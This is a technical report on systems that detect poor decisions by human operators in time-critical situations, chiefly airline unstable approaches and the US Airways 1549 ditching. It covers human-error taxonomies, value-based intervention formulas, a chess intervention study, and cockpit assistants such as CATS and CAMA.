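# Detecting Poor Decisions by a Human Operator in Time-Critical Situations and Alerting Them

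## The problem and its terms

Human factors engineering is the study of how people and machines work together, and one of its oldest practical problems is the operator who is about to do something dangerous without realising it. The operator is the person in control of an aircraft, a vehicle, a plant or a medical treatment. Aviation documents often use "operator" to mean an airline, but here it always means the person. A machine that measures the situation and records the operator's actions may have evidence of a dangerous choice before the operator notices anything wrong. To help, it must then make the operator aware of the danger, or act on the controls itself, while recovery is still possible.

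A poor decision is a choice that was worse than an available alternative, given the information obtainable at the time. The outcome does not affect this judgment, so an operator can make a poor decision that causes no harm.

### An approach that should end in a go-around

An airliner is on final approach to a wet runway in clear weather. At 1,000 feet above the airport, it is above the correct flight path and 35 knots faster than its reference speed, the speed it should have as it crosses the start of the runway. It is descending at 1,500 feet a minute to get back to the path. At 500 feet, its speed and descent rate have improved but are still too high, at 25 knots above the reference speed and 1,300 feet a minute. The crew could go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again, but they continue the approach.

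The figures are made up, but the limits they break are real. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reprints the industry's standard criteria for a stable approach. The aircraft should be on the correct path, set up for landing, flying no more than 20 knots above reference speed, and descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute unless the crew has briefed for a steeper descent. It must meet these criteria by 1,000 feet in cloud and by 500 feet in clear weather. If it is outside the limits below that height, the crew must go around immediately.

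The main danger is running out of runway. According to the rules of thumb in the same study, every 10 knots of excess speed adds 500 feet to the landing distance on a wet surface, and every 10 feet of excess height at the threshold adds 200 feet. If the example aircraft crosses the threshold 20 knots too fast and 30 feet too high, it needs about 1,600 feet more runway than planned.

Crews go around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches and continue in the rest. Blajev and Curtis found that in most crews who landed, nobody decided to continue or mentioned the matter, and the landing "just happened". So the poor decision a machine must detect may not happen at any visible moment. Continuing looks like ordinary flying, but it still counts as a decision because the crew could have gone around at any point.

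### Four steps for the machine

A machine on this flight deck would first have to *observe*. Height, speed, sink rate, flap setting, wind and runway length are easy to obtain because the aircraft already measures or stores them. The machine would also need the crew's actions: where the thrust levers are, whether the speedbrakes are out, and what the pilots have said to each other.

The system then has to infer whether the decision is poor. High speed at 1,000 feet describes the aircraft's state and, by itself, is weak evidence of the crew's judgement. A pilot with the engines at idle and the speedbrakes out may have a workable plan to be stable by 500 feet, but the same speed with the thrust levers forward is much more worrying.

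Even if its inference is right, the machine must still *decide whether to intervene*. It may be better not to, because the crew may be about to correct the problem themselves. A go-around also has its own dangers. Flight crews told Blajev and Curtis that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a performance limit of the aircraft. Blajev and Curtis conclude that a crew should go around only when continuing the unstable approach would be riskier.

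Last, it has to *choose the form* of the intervention, from a quiet indication on a display to taking the controls.

Products already in service, such as Honeywell's SmartLanding, greatly shorten the second step. They compare measurements with preset limits and alert when the aircraft crosses one. Blajev and Curtis think that such automated alerting "could be the single most effective way to improve go-around decisions". This is their judgement rather than a trial result, and Honeywell is among the organisations they thank for contributing.

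### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual vocabulary for human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. Its main distinction is between carrying out a good plan incorrectly and carrying out a bad plan as intended.

A *slip* is a failure of attention during an action, as when a pilot means to turn the speed selector but turns the heading selector beside it. A *lapse* is a failure of memory. The review of definitions in *What do family physicians consider an error?* notes that this makes lapses harder for an onlooker to see. The standard cockpit example is forgetting to set the flaps or lower the landing gear, which Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) use in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*.

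A *mistake* is a wrong plan. For example, a crew may misdiagnose an engine malfunction on take-off and carry out the wrong procedure without error, or a pilot on the way home after a long week may meet a line of thunderstorms and choose to fly through it. A *violation* is a deliberate breach of the rules, as when a pilot authorised to fly only in clear weather regularly flies in marginal conditions. Shappell and Wiegmann distinguish habitual violations like this one, which the authorities often tolerate, from exceptional ones.

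They also exclude a class of perceptual errors that matters for approaches. At night, over dark and featureless ground, a pilot perceives the aircraft as higher than it is. A pilot who descends in response is acting sensibly given what he perceives.

Mistakes are the hardest of these to detect. A slip produces a mismatch between what the pilot wanted and what the aircraft does, and the pilot often catches it within a second or two. A machine with a rough estimate of the pilot's goal could catch it the same way. A mistake "proceeds as intended", as Shappell and Wiegmann put it, so the control movements all fit the plan, and only the plan is wrong. To detect that, the machine needs its own estimate of which plan would have been better. Reason, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, adds that the ideal plan is not always obvious, so people may go on debating a mistake even after someone has spotted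 it. A violation also proceeds as intended, but it can at least be compared with a written rule.

The example approach could be any of the four. The aircraft may be fast because the pilot turned the wrong knob or forgot the flaps. The captain may wrongly believe that the aircraft will slow down in time. Or the crew may know the rule and think it silly, which is plausible because Blajev and Curtis report that pilots do not see the criteria as realistic. Speed and sink rate might look much the same in every case, but the remedies differ. A reminder about flaps corrects the lapse but does not help a captain who believes the aircraft will slow down in time.

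### How many accidents are human error?

Arguments for systems that alert operators to their poor decisions usually begin with the large share of accidents attributed to human error. Shappell and Wiegmann put that share at 70 to 80 percent in civil and military aviation. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) collects figures of 75 percent in aviation, 75 to 96 percent at sea, 80 percent in process plants and 70 percent in oil and gas. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* classifies 41 of 55 South Korean chemical accidents between 2010 and 2017 (about 75 percent) as related to human failure.

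The figures agree less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Shappell and Wiegmann's figure covers accidents due "at least in part" to human error, a criterion that nearly all aviation accidents would meet. They object to stopping at that finding, which they compare to telling patients they are "sick" without looking for the illness. Gursel and colleagues also cite a figure of 90 percent for nuclear power, but it concerns human error as a factor that aggravated the ten most severe recent accidents. For system failures of every kind, they report a share of between 20 and 30 percent.

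The meaning of "error" also varies. The Korean count follows a British scheme in which "human failure" includes deliberate violations. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, Reason at first used "error" for actions that fail in execution and "mistake" for a wrong plan, while an influential American report on medical safety called both "error". A count based on Reason's narrower definition would leave out the poor decisions that this report is about. Gursel and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages depend on definition and method, but still consider them significant.

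Blajev and Curtis write that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. This figure appears to be the product of two others. Approach and landing account for about 65 percent of accidents, and a study of runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway at the end or the side) judged that a go-around would have avoided 83 percent of the excursions. The 54 percent holds only if a go-around would have prevented every other kind of approach and landing accident at the same rate.

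A designer would want to know the share of accidents in which a timely alert about a poor decision would have changed the result. None of these percentages measures that share, which must be smaller than the headline figures, though how much smaller is unclear. The percentages also leave out flights on which crews made the same choice and landed without incident.

### From silence to automatic recovery

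The possible interventions form a range. The example approach gives an illustration of each.

| Intervention | On the example approach | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing happens | Everything |
| Displayed information | The speed reading turns amber | Noticing it, interpreting it, choosing |
| Question | A voice asks whether the crew intends to continue | Making the decision openly |
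| Warning | A voice calls "too high, too fast" | Working out the response |
| Recommended action | A voice calls "go around" | Complying or refusing |
| Automatic recovery | The aircraft adds power and climbs | Taking control back, if the design allows it |

The entries between the first and last rows can all serve as alerts, which are signals meant to make the operator notice or reconsider something while leaving the action to them. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grades alerts by urgency. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. A caution requires immediate awareness, and a warning requires both immediate awareness and an immediate response.

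Silence is less neutral than its place in the table suggests, because it can be ambiguous. Blajev and Curtis discuss calls that one pilot makes to the other only when something is wrong, such as "airspeed". Without a call, the pilot flying cannot tell whether the speed is fine or the other pilot has failed to check it. Blajev and Curtis want pilots to make a call at each set height whether or not there is a problem. In a survey of pilots, crews who followed their company's go-around policy were about four times as likely to have talked about the instability as crews who did not. The survey relies on pilots' recollections, and crews who talk more may differ in other ways, but the result is some reason to take a simple question seriously as an intervention.

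A stronger intervention does more of the operator's job and also changes how the operator works. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a crew who expect a voice to call "go around" may monitor the approach differently from a crew who expect no such call.

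### False alarms, nuisance alerts and misses

A *false alarm* is an alert given when the condition it reports is absent. For example, a faulty sensor overstates the aircraft's speed, and the cockpit system plays a spoken "too fast" alert during a normal approach.

A *nuisance alert* is correct by the system's rules, but the operator does not need it. Blajev and Curtis describe a landing that would produce one. The runway is 12,000 feet long and the aircraft needs 3,500 feet. The crew have agreed beforehand to touch down as far along as 4,000 feet, which is beyond the normal touchdown zone. A "deep landing" alert at the end of that zone would be correct but would not help them.

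A *miss* is a dangerous condition or poor decision that triggers no alert. In the 16 years of data that Blajev and Curtis cite, just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach, and the trouble began only during the landing. A machine that checked the approach only at 1,000 and 500 feet would have missed all of these.

The FAA defines a "false alert" more narrowly, as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensors. That definition works for a fire bell, but an inference about a decision can be wrong even when every sensor works, so the wider definition is the useful one here. How an alert can be wrong also depends on whether it reports a condition or recommends an action. "Too fast" can be checked against the airspeed, but "Go around" is a recommendation to the crew, and on a long dry runway it could be bad advice even when the data are accurate.

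Regulators treat unwanted alerts as a hazard. The US rule on cockpit alerts requires designers to prevent any alert that is "inappropriate or unnecessary" (FAA, 2022). According to the FAA's guidance, frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and lower their confidence in the system, so they may ignore a real alert.

### What "time-critical" changes

The example aircraft, descending at 1,300 feet a minute, is about 23 seconds from the ground at 500 feet and 14 seconds at 300 feet. Premium on Safety (2020) reports an analysis showing that most properly loaded aircraft descending at twice the normal rate can still stop the descent at 300 feet and climb away safely. Over the runway, at 250 feet a second, the aircraft passes the end of a 3,000-foot touchdown zone in 12 seconds. Once the crew deploy the thrust reversers, going around is no longer an option.

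A flight crew in a time-critical situation must act on an alert or disregard it more or less as it stands. They have no time to ask for its reasons or get a second opinion, as a doctor could when doubting a computer's advice on a slow illness. For the most urgent alerts, which include terrain and windshear warnings, the FAA wants crews to understand the specific problem without consulting any other instrument and to respond almost by instinct. It also advises against starting a voice message with "don't", because a pilot who misses that word could hear the opposite instruction.

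Options also shrink as time passes. Asking the crew a question is reasonable at 1,000 feet but close to useless at 100. Waiting gives the machine better evidence about what the crew are doing, but it uses up the seconds in which they could respond. The limit is the *last useful moment*, the latest point at which an alert still leaves the operator enough time to react and recover, and it comes well before the accident.

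Any machine of this kind carries three risks. The first is that false alarms can teach operators to ignore it. False alarms are hard to avoid when poor decisions are rare, because even a small error rate across many good decisions produces many of them. The second is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. This becomes a risk when the machine's judgement replaces that of a competent adult who may have good reasons for the choice. The third is that the operator can gradually lose authority. A captain, for example, could still be answerable for a flight but no longer have the practical power to decide how it ends.

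## What makes a decision poor

A machine on the flight deck can't wait to see how a decision turns out before judging it. Even an investigator with months to spare learns little about a decision from one outcome, because a crew can land safely from a reckless approach or crash after a sensible one.

### How unstable approaches end

Nearly all decisions to continue an unstable approach end safely, even though they break the rule requiring a go-around. Unstable approaches make up between 3.5 and 4 percent of all approaches, according to Blajev and Curtis. Since crews continue at least 95 percent of them, a million approaches produce at least 33,000 landings that break the rule. If even one in a thousand of these landings ended in an accident, airlines would have more than 30 such accidents per million flights, many times their actual rate.

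The pattern is old and seems to be persisting. AIN's trade-press article *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) gives much the same go-around rate. The UK Civil Aviation Authority warns in its safety notice *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that the number of unstable approaches continued to landing has gone up. The pattern isn't inevitable, though. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their crews comply almost every time.

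The rule does reflect a real danger. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists an unstable approach as a contributing factor in 26 percent of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. If at most 4 percent of approaches are unstable and they contribute to 26 percent of the accidents, an unstable approach is roughly eight to ten times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident. This estimate is crude, because the two percentages come from different data and analysts who know that an aircraft crashed may be quicker to list instability as a factor. Still, a choice can make an accident several times as likely and almost always turn out well.

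Pilots seem to recognise, at least afterwards, that a decision can be poor even when the flight ends well. In Blajev and Curtis's survey, pilots who recalled continuing an unstable approach mostly agreed that the landing had been normal (an average of about 4.7 on a six-point scale) and disagreed that it had been hard (about 1.5). Yet they leaned towards agreeing that they should have decided differently (about 4.1). Pilots who recalled a go-around strongly agreed that they had made the right decision (about 5.7).

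Blajev and Curtis doubt that this regret has much influence on the next approach. They describe a "normalization of deviance", in which crews and their managers come to see landings that break the rules as normal. A machine that learned only from outcomes could make a similar mistake, since its records would contain well over a thousand safe landings for every accident.

### US Airways 1549

Hindsight can also make a good decision look poor. In January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, with 155 people aboard, hit a flock of geese just after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all thrust, and the aircraft never climbed above about 3,060 feet. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and everyone survived. People later argued publicly about whether he should have turned back to LaGuardia.

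The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, had pilots try the alternative in a simulator at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. They started from a point shortly before the loss of thrust and headed for LaGuardia or for Teterboro, a smaller airport in New Jersey.

| Attempted return | Usable runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia runway 13, immediate turn | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia runway 22, immediate turn | 6 | 2 |
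| Teterboro runway 19, immediate turn | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, turn after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

CBS News, citing the investigation's documents, reported that the aircraft would have "barely" made it back with an immediate turn. That is a generous reading, since only 8 of the 15 simulator runs succeeded. The NTSB had also fully briefed the simulator pilots on the manoeuvre, so they did not have to diagnose the problem or decide what to do.

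The real crew had to do both. The captain took the controls 12 seconds after the strike and called for the checklist for a double engine failure five seconds later. The first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that no pilot could have restarted. He couldn't have known this, because nothing on the aircraft showed how badly the birds had damaged the engines. About a minute after the strike, the captain told controllers that he doubted they could reach LaGuardia.

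The investigators chose the 35-second delay to allow for the time a crew needs to recognise the problem and decide on a plan. They tested the delayed turn only once, and that one failure is weak evidence by itself. But nearly half of the immediate turns also failed, and a delay could only make the return harder.

The captain also had to consider what would happen if he was wrong. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if the aircraft then fell short of the runway he would have had nowhere else to land. The direct route back crossed Manhattan. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the highest probability of a survivable accident.

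By the definition used here, the choice to ditch was not poor, even though a returning aircraft might have landed on a runway. The case for turning back depends on facts that the crew could not obtain in time, but that better instruments could supply. The NTSB recommended developing engine controls that show pilots whether an engine can regain thrust. Such a system would have saved the first officer the half-minute he spent trying to restart the engines. A machine that also calculated the glide could have shown almost at once that a runway was within reach. Its advice would still have had to allow for the seconds the crew needed to hear it, believe it and begin the turn.

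### Compared with what?

If outcomes are not a suitable standard for judging a decision, the machine must compare the operator's choice with something else. Four obvious candidates are the written procedure, the choice an average expert would make, the computed optimum, and the best choice this particular operator can carry out.

A *written procedure* has the advantage that the operator knows it beforehand and anyone can check the result, but somebody still has to turn it into measurements. Data4Safety, a European programme that pools airline flight data, did this with 12 criteria in its *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) and tested them on about 1.4 million flights. An approach counts as unstable if it meets at least three of the criteria above 500 feet or at least one below 500 feet.

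The classification of the example approach depends heavily on such details. Between 1,000 and 500 feet, the aircraft's speed and descent rate meet two criteria, so the classification depends on whether it is also far enough above the correct path to meet a third. Just below 500 feet, being 25 knots too fast for three seconds would determine the classification by itself. According to Blajev and Curtis, most airlines' policies require a go-around as soon as the aircraft exceeds any one limit. Data4Safety tried flagging descents faster than the industry's standard limit of 1,000 feet a minute over periods as short as three seconds, but this produced large numbers of false positives, so it settled on 1,200 feet a minute for at least five seconds.

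Procedures also fail in situations that their writers did not foresee. Airbus had designed the checklist used on flight 1549 for engine failures above 20,000 feet, and the crew got through only about a third of it. The captain had already started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, although the crew never reached that item on the checklist. The NTSB judged this step critical because it kept the aircraft's stall protection working. A machine that compared the crew's actions with the checklist would have flagged it as an error.

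Blajev and Curtis want rules to allow some flexibility. For example, if a policy requires touchdown within seven seconds of crossing the threshold, they would let the crew agree beforehand to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway.

An *average expert* would make allowances of this kind without a special clause. When Blajev and Curtis gave pilots hypothetical approaches, poor braking conditions on the runway had a particularly large effect on when the pilots would go around. But experts disagree. In a separate survey, pilots at six North American airlines gave 2,035 responses on the lowest height from which they believed they could safely go around in various conditions. For an aircraft 20 to 25 knots too fast, 13 percent chose 1,000 feet, 30 percent chose 500 feet and 21 percent chose the start of the runway. The question was somewhat loosely worded, but the answers vary too much for a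 single figure to represent them.

Defining the "average expert" by what experts actually do creates a worse problem. Airline pilots are experts, and they continue nearly all unstable approaches, so a machine that used their usual behaviour as its standard would almost never alert a pilot who continued one.

The *computed optimum* is the choice with the best expected result when everything after it goes as well as possible. It doesn't depend on custom or on a rule-writer's foresight, but it assumes that the pilot flies flawlessly and, usually, starts at once. For flight 1549, this calculation could easily have favoured the immediate turn that briefed pilots completed only about half the time.

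The remaining standard is *the best choice this person can carry through*. It fits the definition of a poor decision most closely, since an alternative the operator cannot execute is hardly available to them. It is also the hardest to apply, because the machine must both evaluate the decision and predict what the operator will do afterward.

### The value of a state and the value of an action

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, has a notation for describing an operator's choices. A *state*, s, is the situation at one moment. An *action*, a, is something the operator could do in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let H be the human policy, which represents the operator's own habits and skill. A machine can estimate H from records of how people have acted.

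The value of a state s, Vᴴ(s), is the average result from s if the operator makes all the remaining choices in their usual way. If a safe landing counts as 1 and anything else as 0, Vᴴ(s) is the probability that this operator lands safely from s.

The value of an action, Qᴴ(s, a), is the average result if the operator takes action a now and goes back to their usual way of choosing afterwards. Two equations connect them:

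Qᴴ(s, a) = the average of [R(s, a) + Vᴴ(s′)]

Vᴴ(s) = the sum over all actions a of H(a | s) × Qᴴ(s, a)

R(s, a) is any immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and H(a | s) is the probability that the operator would choose a in state s. In the second equation, Vᴴ is the average of the Q values weighted by H(a | s).

The gain from a single correction is the difference between them:

gain = Qᴴ(s, a) − Vᴴ(s)

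If the gain is positive, the operator would do better on average by taking action a than by choosing for themselves. No action would have a positive gain for a perfect decision-maker, because their usual choice would already be the best one. A real person often has an action available whose Q is higher than V, and the machine can look for the moments when the difference is largest.

This formula suits a machine that alerts the operator before they act. If the operator has already begun some action b, the machine should compare alternatives with b, and the gain becomes Qᴴ(s, a) − Qᴴ(s, b). The decision to take b is poor if this difference is large for some available action a. In both formulas, the state s can contain only what the evidence supports. When nobody knows how badly the engines are damaged, as on flight 1549, the values have to be averages over the possibilities.

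### A worked example

A light aircraft's engine fails shortly after take-off. The pilot can turn back to the runway or land in a field ahead. The probabilities below are invented.

| Action | Chance of success, ideal pilot | Chance of success, this pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back to the runway | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Land in the field ahead | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The turn is the optimal manoeuvre because an ideal pilot who attempts it succeeds 95 percent of the time. The actual pilot has an 80 percent chance of holding a safe speed through the steep turn and then a 60 percent chance of judging the glide to the runway correctly, which gives a 48 percent chance of success overall. Landing straight ahead takes much less skill, although the field is rough enough to lower even an ideal pilot's chance of success.

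Suppose that this pilot, left alone, would turn back three times out of four. The value of the state is then

Vᴴ = 0.75 × 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.56.

A machine that recommends the optimum will recommend the turn. That advice has a gain of 0.48 − 0.56, or −0.08, so it is worse than giving no advice. Recommending the field has a gain of 0.80 − 0.56, or +0.24. If the pilot has already started to turn, the possible gain from recommending the field rises to 0.80 − 0.48, or 0.32, but it shrinks every second as the field becomes harder to reach.

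The answer would depend on the pilot. The system should tell a pilot to turn back if their chance of completing the turn is above 0.80. Two pilots in identical aircraft could therefore receive opposite advice, and the one rated less skilled might reasonably resent it. The answer would also change if an automatic recovery system flew the aircraft. If it could complete the turn and the landing as well as the ideal pilot, it should use the first column, because the human's weaknesses would no longer affect the result.

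### The chess study

Chess is convenient for testing this reasoning because there are billions of recorded games by players of known skill, and computer programs that play almost perfectly. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) compared two ways of correcting a player's move. One used the top move from Stockfish, a leading chess program that evaluates moves on the assumption that near-perfect play will follow. The other, called Valuemax, used the move with the highest Qᴴ for a player of that rating.

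The human values are estimated with a neural network trained on 256 million positions from fast online games. For a player of any rating, the network predicts the next move and the game's result.

They first simulated a single correction. They drew 100,000 positions each from games by players rated 800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400. In every position they tried the move the person had played, Stockfish's move and Valuemax's move. The network then played out the rest of the game 64 times, imitating a player of the original rating on both sides.

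Valuemax did best at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish shrank from a little more than 2 percentage points at 800 to about 0.3 at 2400. The theory predicts this narrowing, because the closer a player comes to perfect play, the less it matters whose follow-up moves the adviser assumes. The differences are small, and the test somewhat favored Valuemax, since the network that chose its moves also simulated the human's later moves.

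A second set of simulations allowed repeated corrections within a game. Valuemax outperformed Stockfish until the machine was overriding about half of the moves of players rated 800, or about 5 percent of the moves of players rated 2400. Beyond those limits, Stockfish's moves gave better results, because the machine was making so many of the later choices that the human policy no longer described how the game would continue. An adviser needs a good model of its operator if it intervenes only once, but can rely more on the computed optimum if it intervenes constantly.

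Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players through local chess clubs, with ratings between 800 and 2400. Each played 30 games, for a total of 600: 10 starting after a human-style move, 10 after Stockfish's move and 10 after Valuemax's. The players saw the board with the chosen move already made and finished the game against the network. They had three minutes each, plus two seconds per move, so they were at least playing under time pressure.

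Players rated below 2000 won clearly more often after Valuemax's moves than after either alternative. Among the strongest players, Valuemax had no advantage over Stockfish.

These results look much larger than the simulated ones, partly because the researchers picked positions in which the network predicted that Valuemax would beat both alternatives by at least 20 points. With typical positions, they would have needed tens of thousands of games to detect a difference of one or two points. The trial tests whether these predicted advantages are real. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary player would gain over an ordinary game, and the simulations suggest that this gain would be small.

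The network's predictions were far off. It had predicted a gap of at least 20 points at every rating, but the weakest players showed a gap of more than 35 points and the strongest showed none. The network seems to have overestimated how well weak players would follow up Stockfish's moves and underestimated how well strong players would. It was trained on 256 million positions, and its predictions were still this far off in the cases selected for their large predicted gains. A cockpit system would need a model of how pilots handle a rare emergency, which would be built from far fewer examples and could easily do worse. If the system underestimated a good pilot, it would steer them away from the better manoeuvre.

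The players also could not refuse the advice, because the move was already on the board. As Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge, the trial therefore measured what happens when people follow advice, but not whether they would follow it. If an operator accepts a recommendation with probability c and otherwise carries on as before, the expected gain falls to c × (Qᴴ − Vᴴ). In the engine-failure example, a pilot who would accept "land ahead" only one time in three gains 8 points from it on average instead of 24. Because c probably differs between recommendations, it can be better to recommend the second-best action if the pilot is more likely to take it.

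## Inferring a poor decision from an operator's actions

The formulas for the value of an action take the situation and the action as given. In a real cockpit, the machine can measure a steep descent, but whether the descent is a poor decision may depend on the pilot's beliefs and goals, which no sensor records. Engineers have tried five methods of dealing with this problem, the simplest of which is to ignore those beliefs and goals.

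### Projecting the trajectory

A machine can use an aircraft's position and speed to predict its path over the next minute, then check that path against a terrain map or the positions of other aircraft. This requires accurate measurements, an accurate map and an assumption about how the aircraft will move.

The machine's assumption about what the operator will do next greatly affects when it alerts. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 180 knots towards a ridge 3 nautical miles away that rises 1,000 feet above its present height. If the machine assumes that the aircraft will continue straight ahead, it predicts a collision in 60 seconds and can alert the pilot immediately, but a pilot who was about to turn up the valley doesn't need the alert. The machine could instead assume that the pilot will make the best available escape. If the aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it needs 30 seconds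 to clear the ridge. Allowing 5 seconds for the pilot to react and 5 for the climb to begin, the alert must come at least 40 seconds, or 2 nautical miles, before the ridge. Waiting until shortly before that point avoids bothering pilots who turn in the meantime, but it uses up almost all of the 20 seconds of slack.

*Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), an experimental assistant for German military transport crews. CAMA checked escape paths, which the aircraft could fly at the limits of its performance, against a terrain database, then gave a warning and generated an evasive path. Auto GCAS, the automatic recovery system on some US fighters, works on a similar principle.

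Projection works less well near airports, because the projected path of every normal landing meets the ground. The designer has to relax the alert close to a runway, which means assuming that the pilot intends to land there. So even this method depends on a guess about intent, most of all during the approach, when many accidents happen.

Projection also detects hazards rather than the decisions that lead to them. The fast, high airliner from the opening example is in danger of running off the far end of a wet runway, not of an imminent collision. A projection shows that danger only if the machine also predicts where the crew will touch down and how hard they will brake. When the projection no longer depends on those predictions, a minute or more may have passed since the crew made the poor decision.

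### Comparing actions with the procedure

A pilot's actions can reveal a problem before the aircraft's path does. *Pilot interaction with automated airborne decision making systems* describes an early program that compared pilots' actions with a script and dealt mainly with slips during checklists. A script is brittle, though, because pilots often have several acceptable ways of doing the same job.

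NASA's Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS) was more flexible. Its model divides flying a Boeing 757 into smaller and smaller activities, down to single actions such as pressing a switch. Each activity has conditions under which a pilot should preferably do it. CATS predicts an action when the current situation meets the action's conditions and those of every activity above it. It doesn't store a fixed order of steps, so it can predict two actions at once.

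*Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data* (Callantine, 2002) applies CATS to data from a real NASA 757. In the paper's example, a controller clears the crew to climb from 12,000 to 16,000 feet, and CATS predicts that a pilot will dial the new altitude into the autopilot panel. A pilot instead presses the switch for VNAV, a mode in which the flight computer manages the climb. CATS has no matching prediction, so it leaves the press unclassified and continues to process data. VNAV can't engage until somebody sets a new altitude. When the aircraft is still holding 12,000 feet some moments later, CATS flags the press as an error.

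One pilot then presses VNAV again before the other has finished dialling, and CATS flags that as well. Next, the crew twice presses the switch for a simpler climb mode. VNAV is the preferred mode in the model here, but the simpler mode engages, and CATS accepts both presses as a correct alternative. A fixed script would have counted them as two more errors.

CATS can be this tolerant because it evaluates an unexpected action by its effect, but this delays detection. It identified the first error only after the aircraft had failed to respond, which the pilots could see for themselves. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters in a climb at 12,000 feet but would at 200 feet.

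The method also needs nearly complete information. The data from this aircraft left out what the pilots typed into the flight management computer, so CATS couldn't check those actions, and the clearances came from observations in the cockpit. Callantine says that the errors were insignificant and that strict procedures are an unreasonable standard for a test flight. His example shows that the method can work on real data, at 12 to 22 times real-time speed on a 2002 computer, but it doesn't include a rate of misses or false alarms.

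CATS also shares the limits of any written procedure. It will miss a mistake that the crew make while following the checklist, unless its conditions include the evidence that the checklist is wrong. It may also flag a justified departure from procedure, such as the one on flight 1549.

### Error or intent: the early cockpit assistants

A pilot who departs from the procedure may have made an error or changed the plan. Intent inference, which estimates a person's goals and beliefs from their actions, is used to tell the two apart.

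Military laboratories took up the problem in the 1980s. *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface* describes the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate programs as among the first attempts to build a large interface that adapts to its user. The US Army's later Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, built for helicopters, estimated the crew's intent and automatically selected display pages and symbols. A wrong guess about intent in such a system usually does no more harm than showing the pilot an unwanted page.

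Reiner Onken's group in Munich developed a cockpit assistant called CASSY, the predecessor of CAMA. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reports that CASSY went through extensive simulator tests and then flew successfully on a German research aircraft.

CAMA used two models of the pilot to distinguish errors from intentional deviations. One described correct behaviour according to handbooks and air traffic rules, and the other described the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot's behaviour differed from both, CAMA compared it with the mission goals and the flight plan, and classified it as an error or an intent. It responded to an error with a warning and a proposed correction. If it classified the behaviour as an intent, it changed its own plan to fit the pilot's without a warning, so the pilot could change course for a good reason without having to explain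 it.

This works as long as the designers anticipated the pilot's reason. Lenz and Onken accept that crews may act on factors the designers left out. When that happened, CAMA treated the crew's action as new information and replanned. The difficult period is the first few seconds, before CAMA has replanned, when an action taken for a good but unforeseen reason looks like an error.

Ten German Air Force transport pilots tried CAMA in a simulator in 1997 and 1998, each flying a full mission three times. They rated it as improving safety, mission efficiency and their chances of survival. Lenz and Onken add that the pilots needed little training time. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how often CAMA mistook an intention for an error, which would be the most useful figure.

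The American Hazard Monitor partly avoided the need to infer poor decisions. Skidmore, Zenyuh and colleagues write in *Dual use applications of hazard monitoring* that it was meant to help operators recover from hazardous situations "rather than attempting to prevent operator errors". An operator probably wants to know about a dangerous situation, whatever caused it. But alerting the operator only once the situation is dangerous loses the time between the poor decision and the danger.

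A later European project, A-PiMod, replaced some of the hand-written knowledge with statistics. *Aircraft Pilot Intention Recognition for Advanced Cockpit Assistance Systems* describes its hidden Markov model, which treats the pilot's intention as an unseen state that changes over time and makes some cockpit actions more probable than others. The researchers trained and evaluated it on data from pilots in a flight simulator. The model outputs the most probable current intention and, like CAMA, can only choose from intentions that somebody has put into it.

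### Inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions will reach it. Inverse planning goes the other way, from the actions back to the goal. The link between them is an assumption that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, though not every time. In symbols,

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a; g)) ÷ the sum over all actions a′ of exp(β × Q(s, a′; g))

Here Q(s, a; g) is the value of action a in situation s for a person with goal g. The number β sets how reliably people pick the better action. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best action. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) sets β to 1.

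People act on the situation as they believe it to be, so the machine has to consider their beliefs as well as their goals. If b is a belief about the situation, Bayes' rule gives

P(g, b | actions so far) ∝ P(g, b) × P(a₁ | b, g) × P(a₂ | b, g) × …

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out a fuller version in which beliefs can change at every step. To do the calculation, the program lists every combination of goal and starting situation, gives each one a weight equal to its prior probability, and multiplies that weight by the probability of each new action under that combination. Combinations that predict the actions badly lose weight relative to the others.

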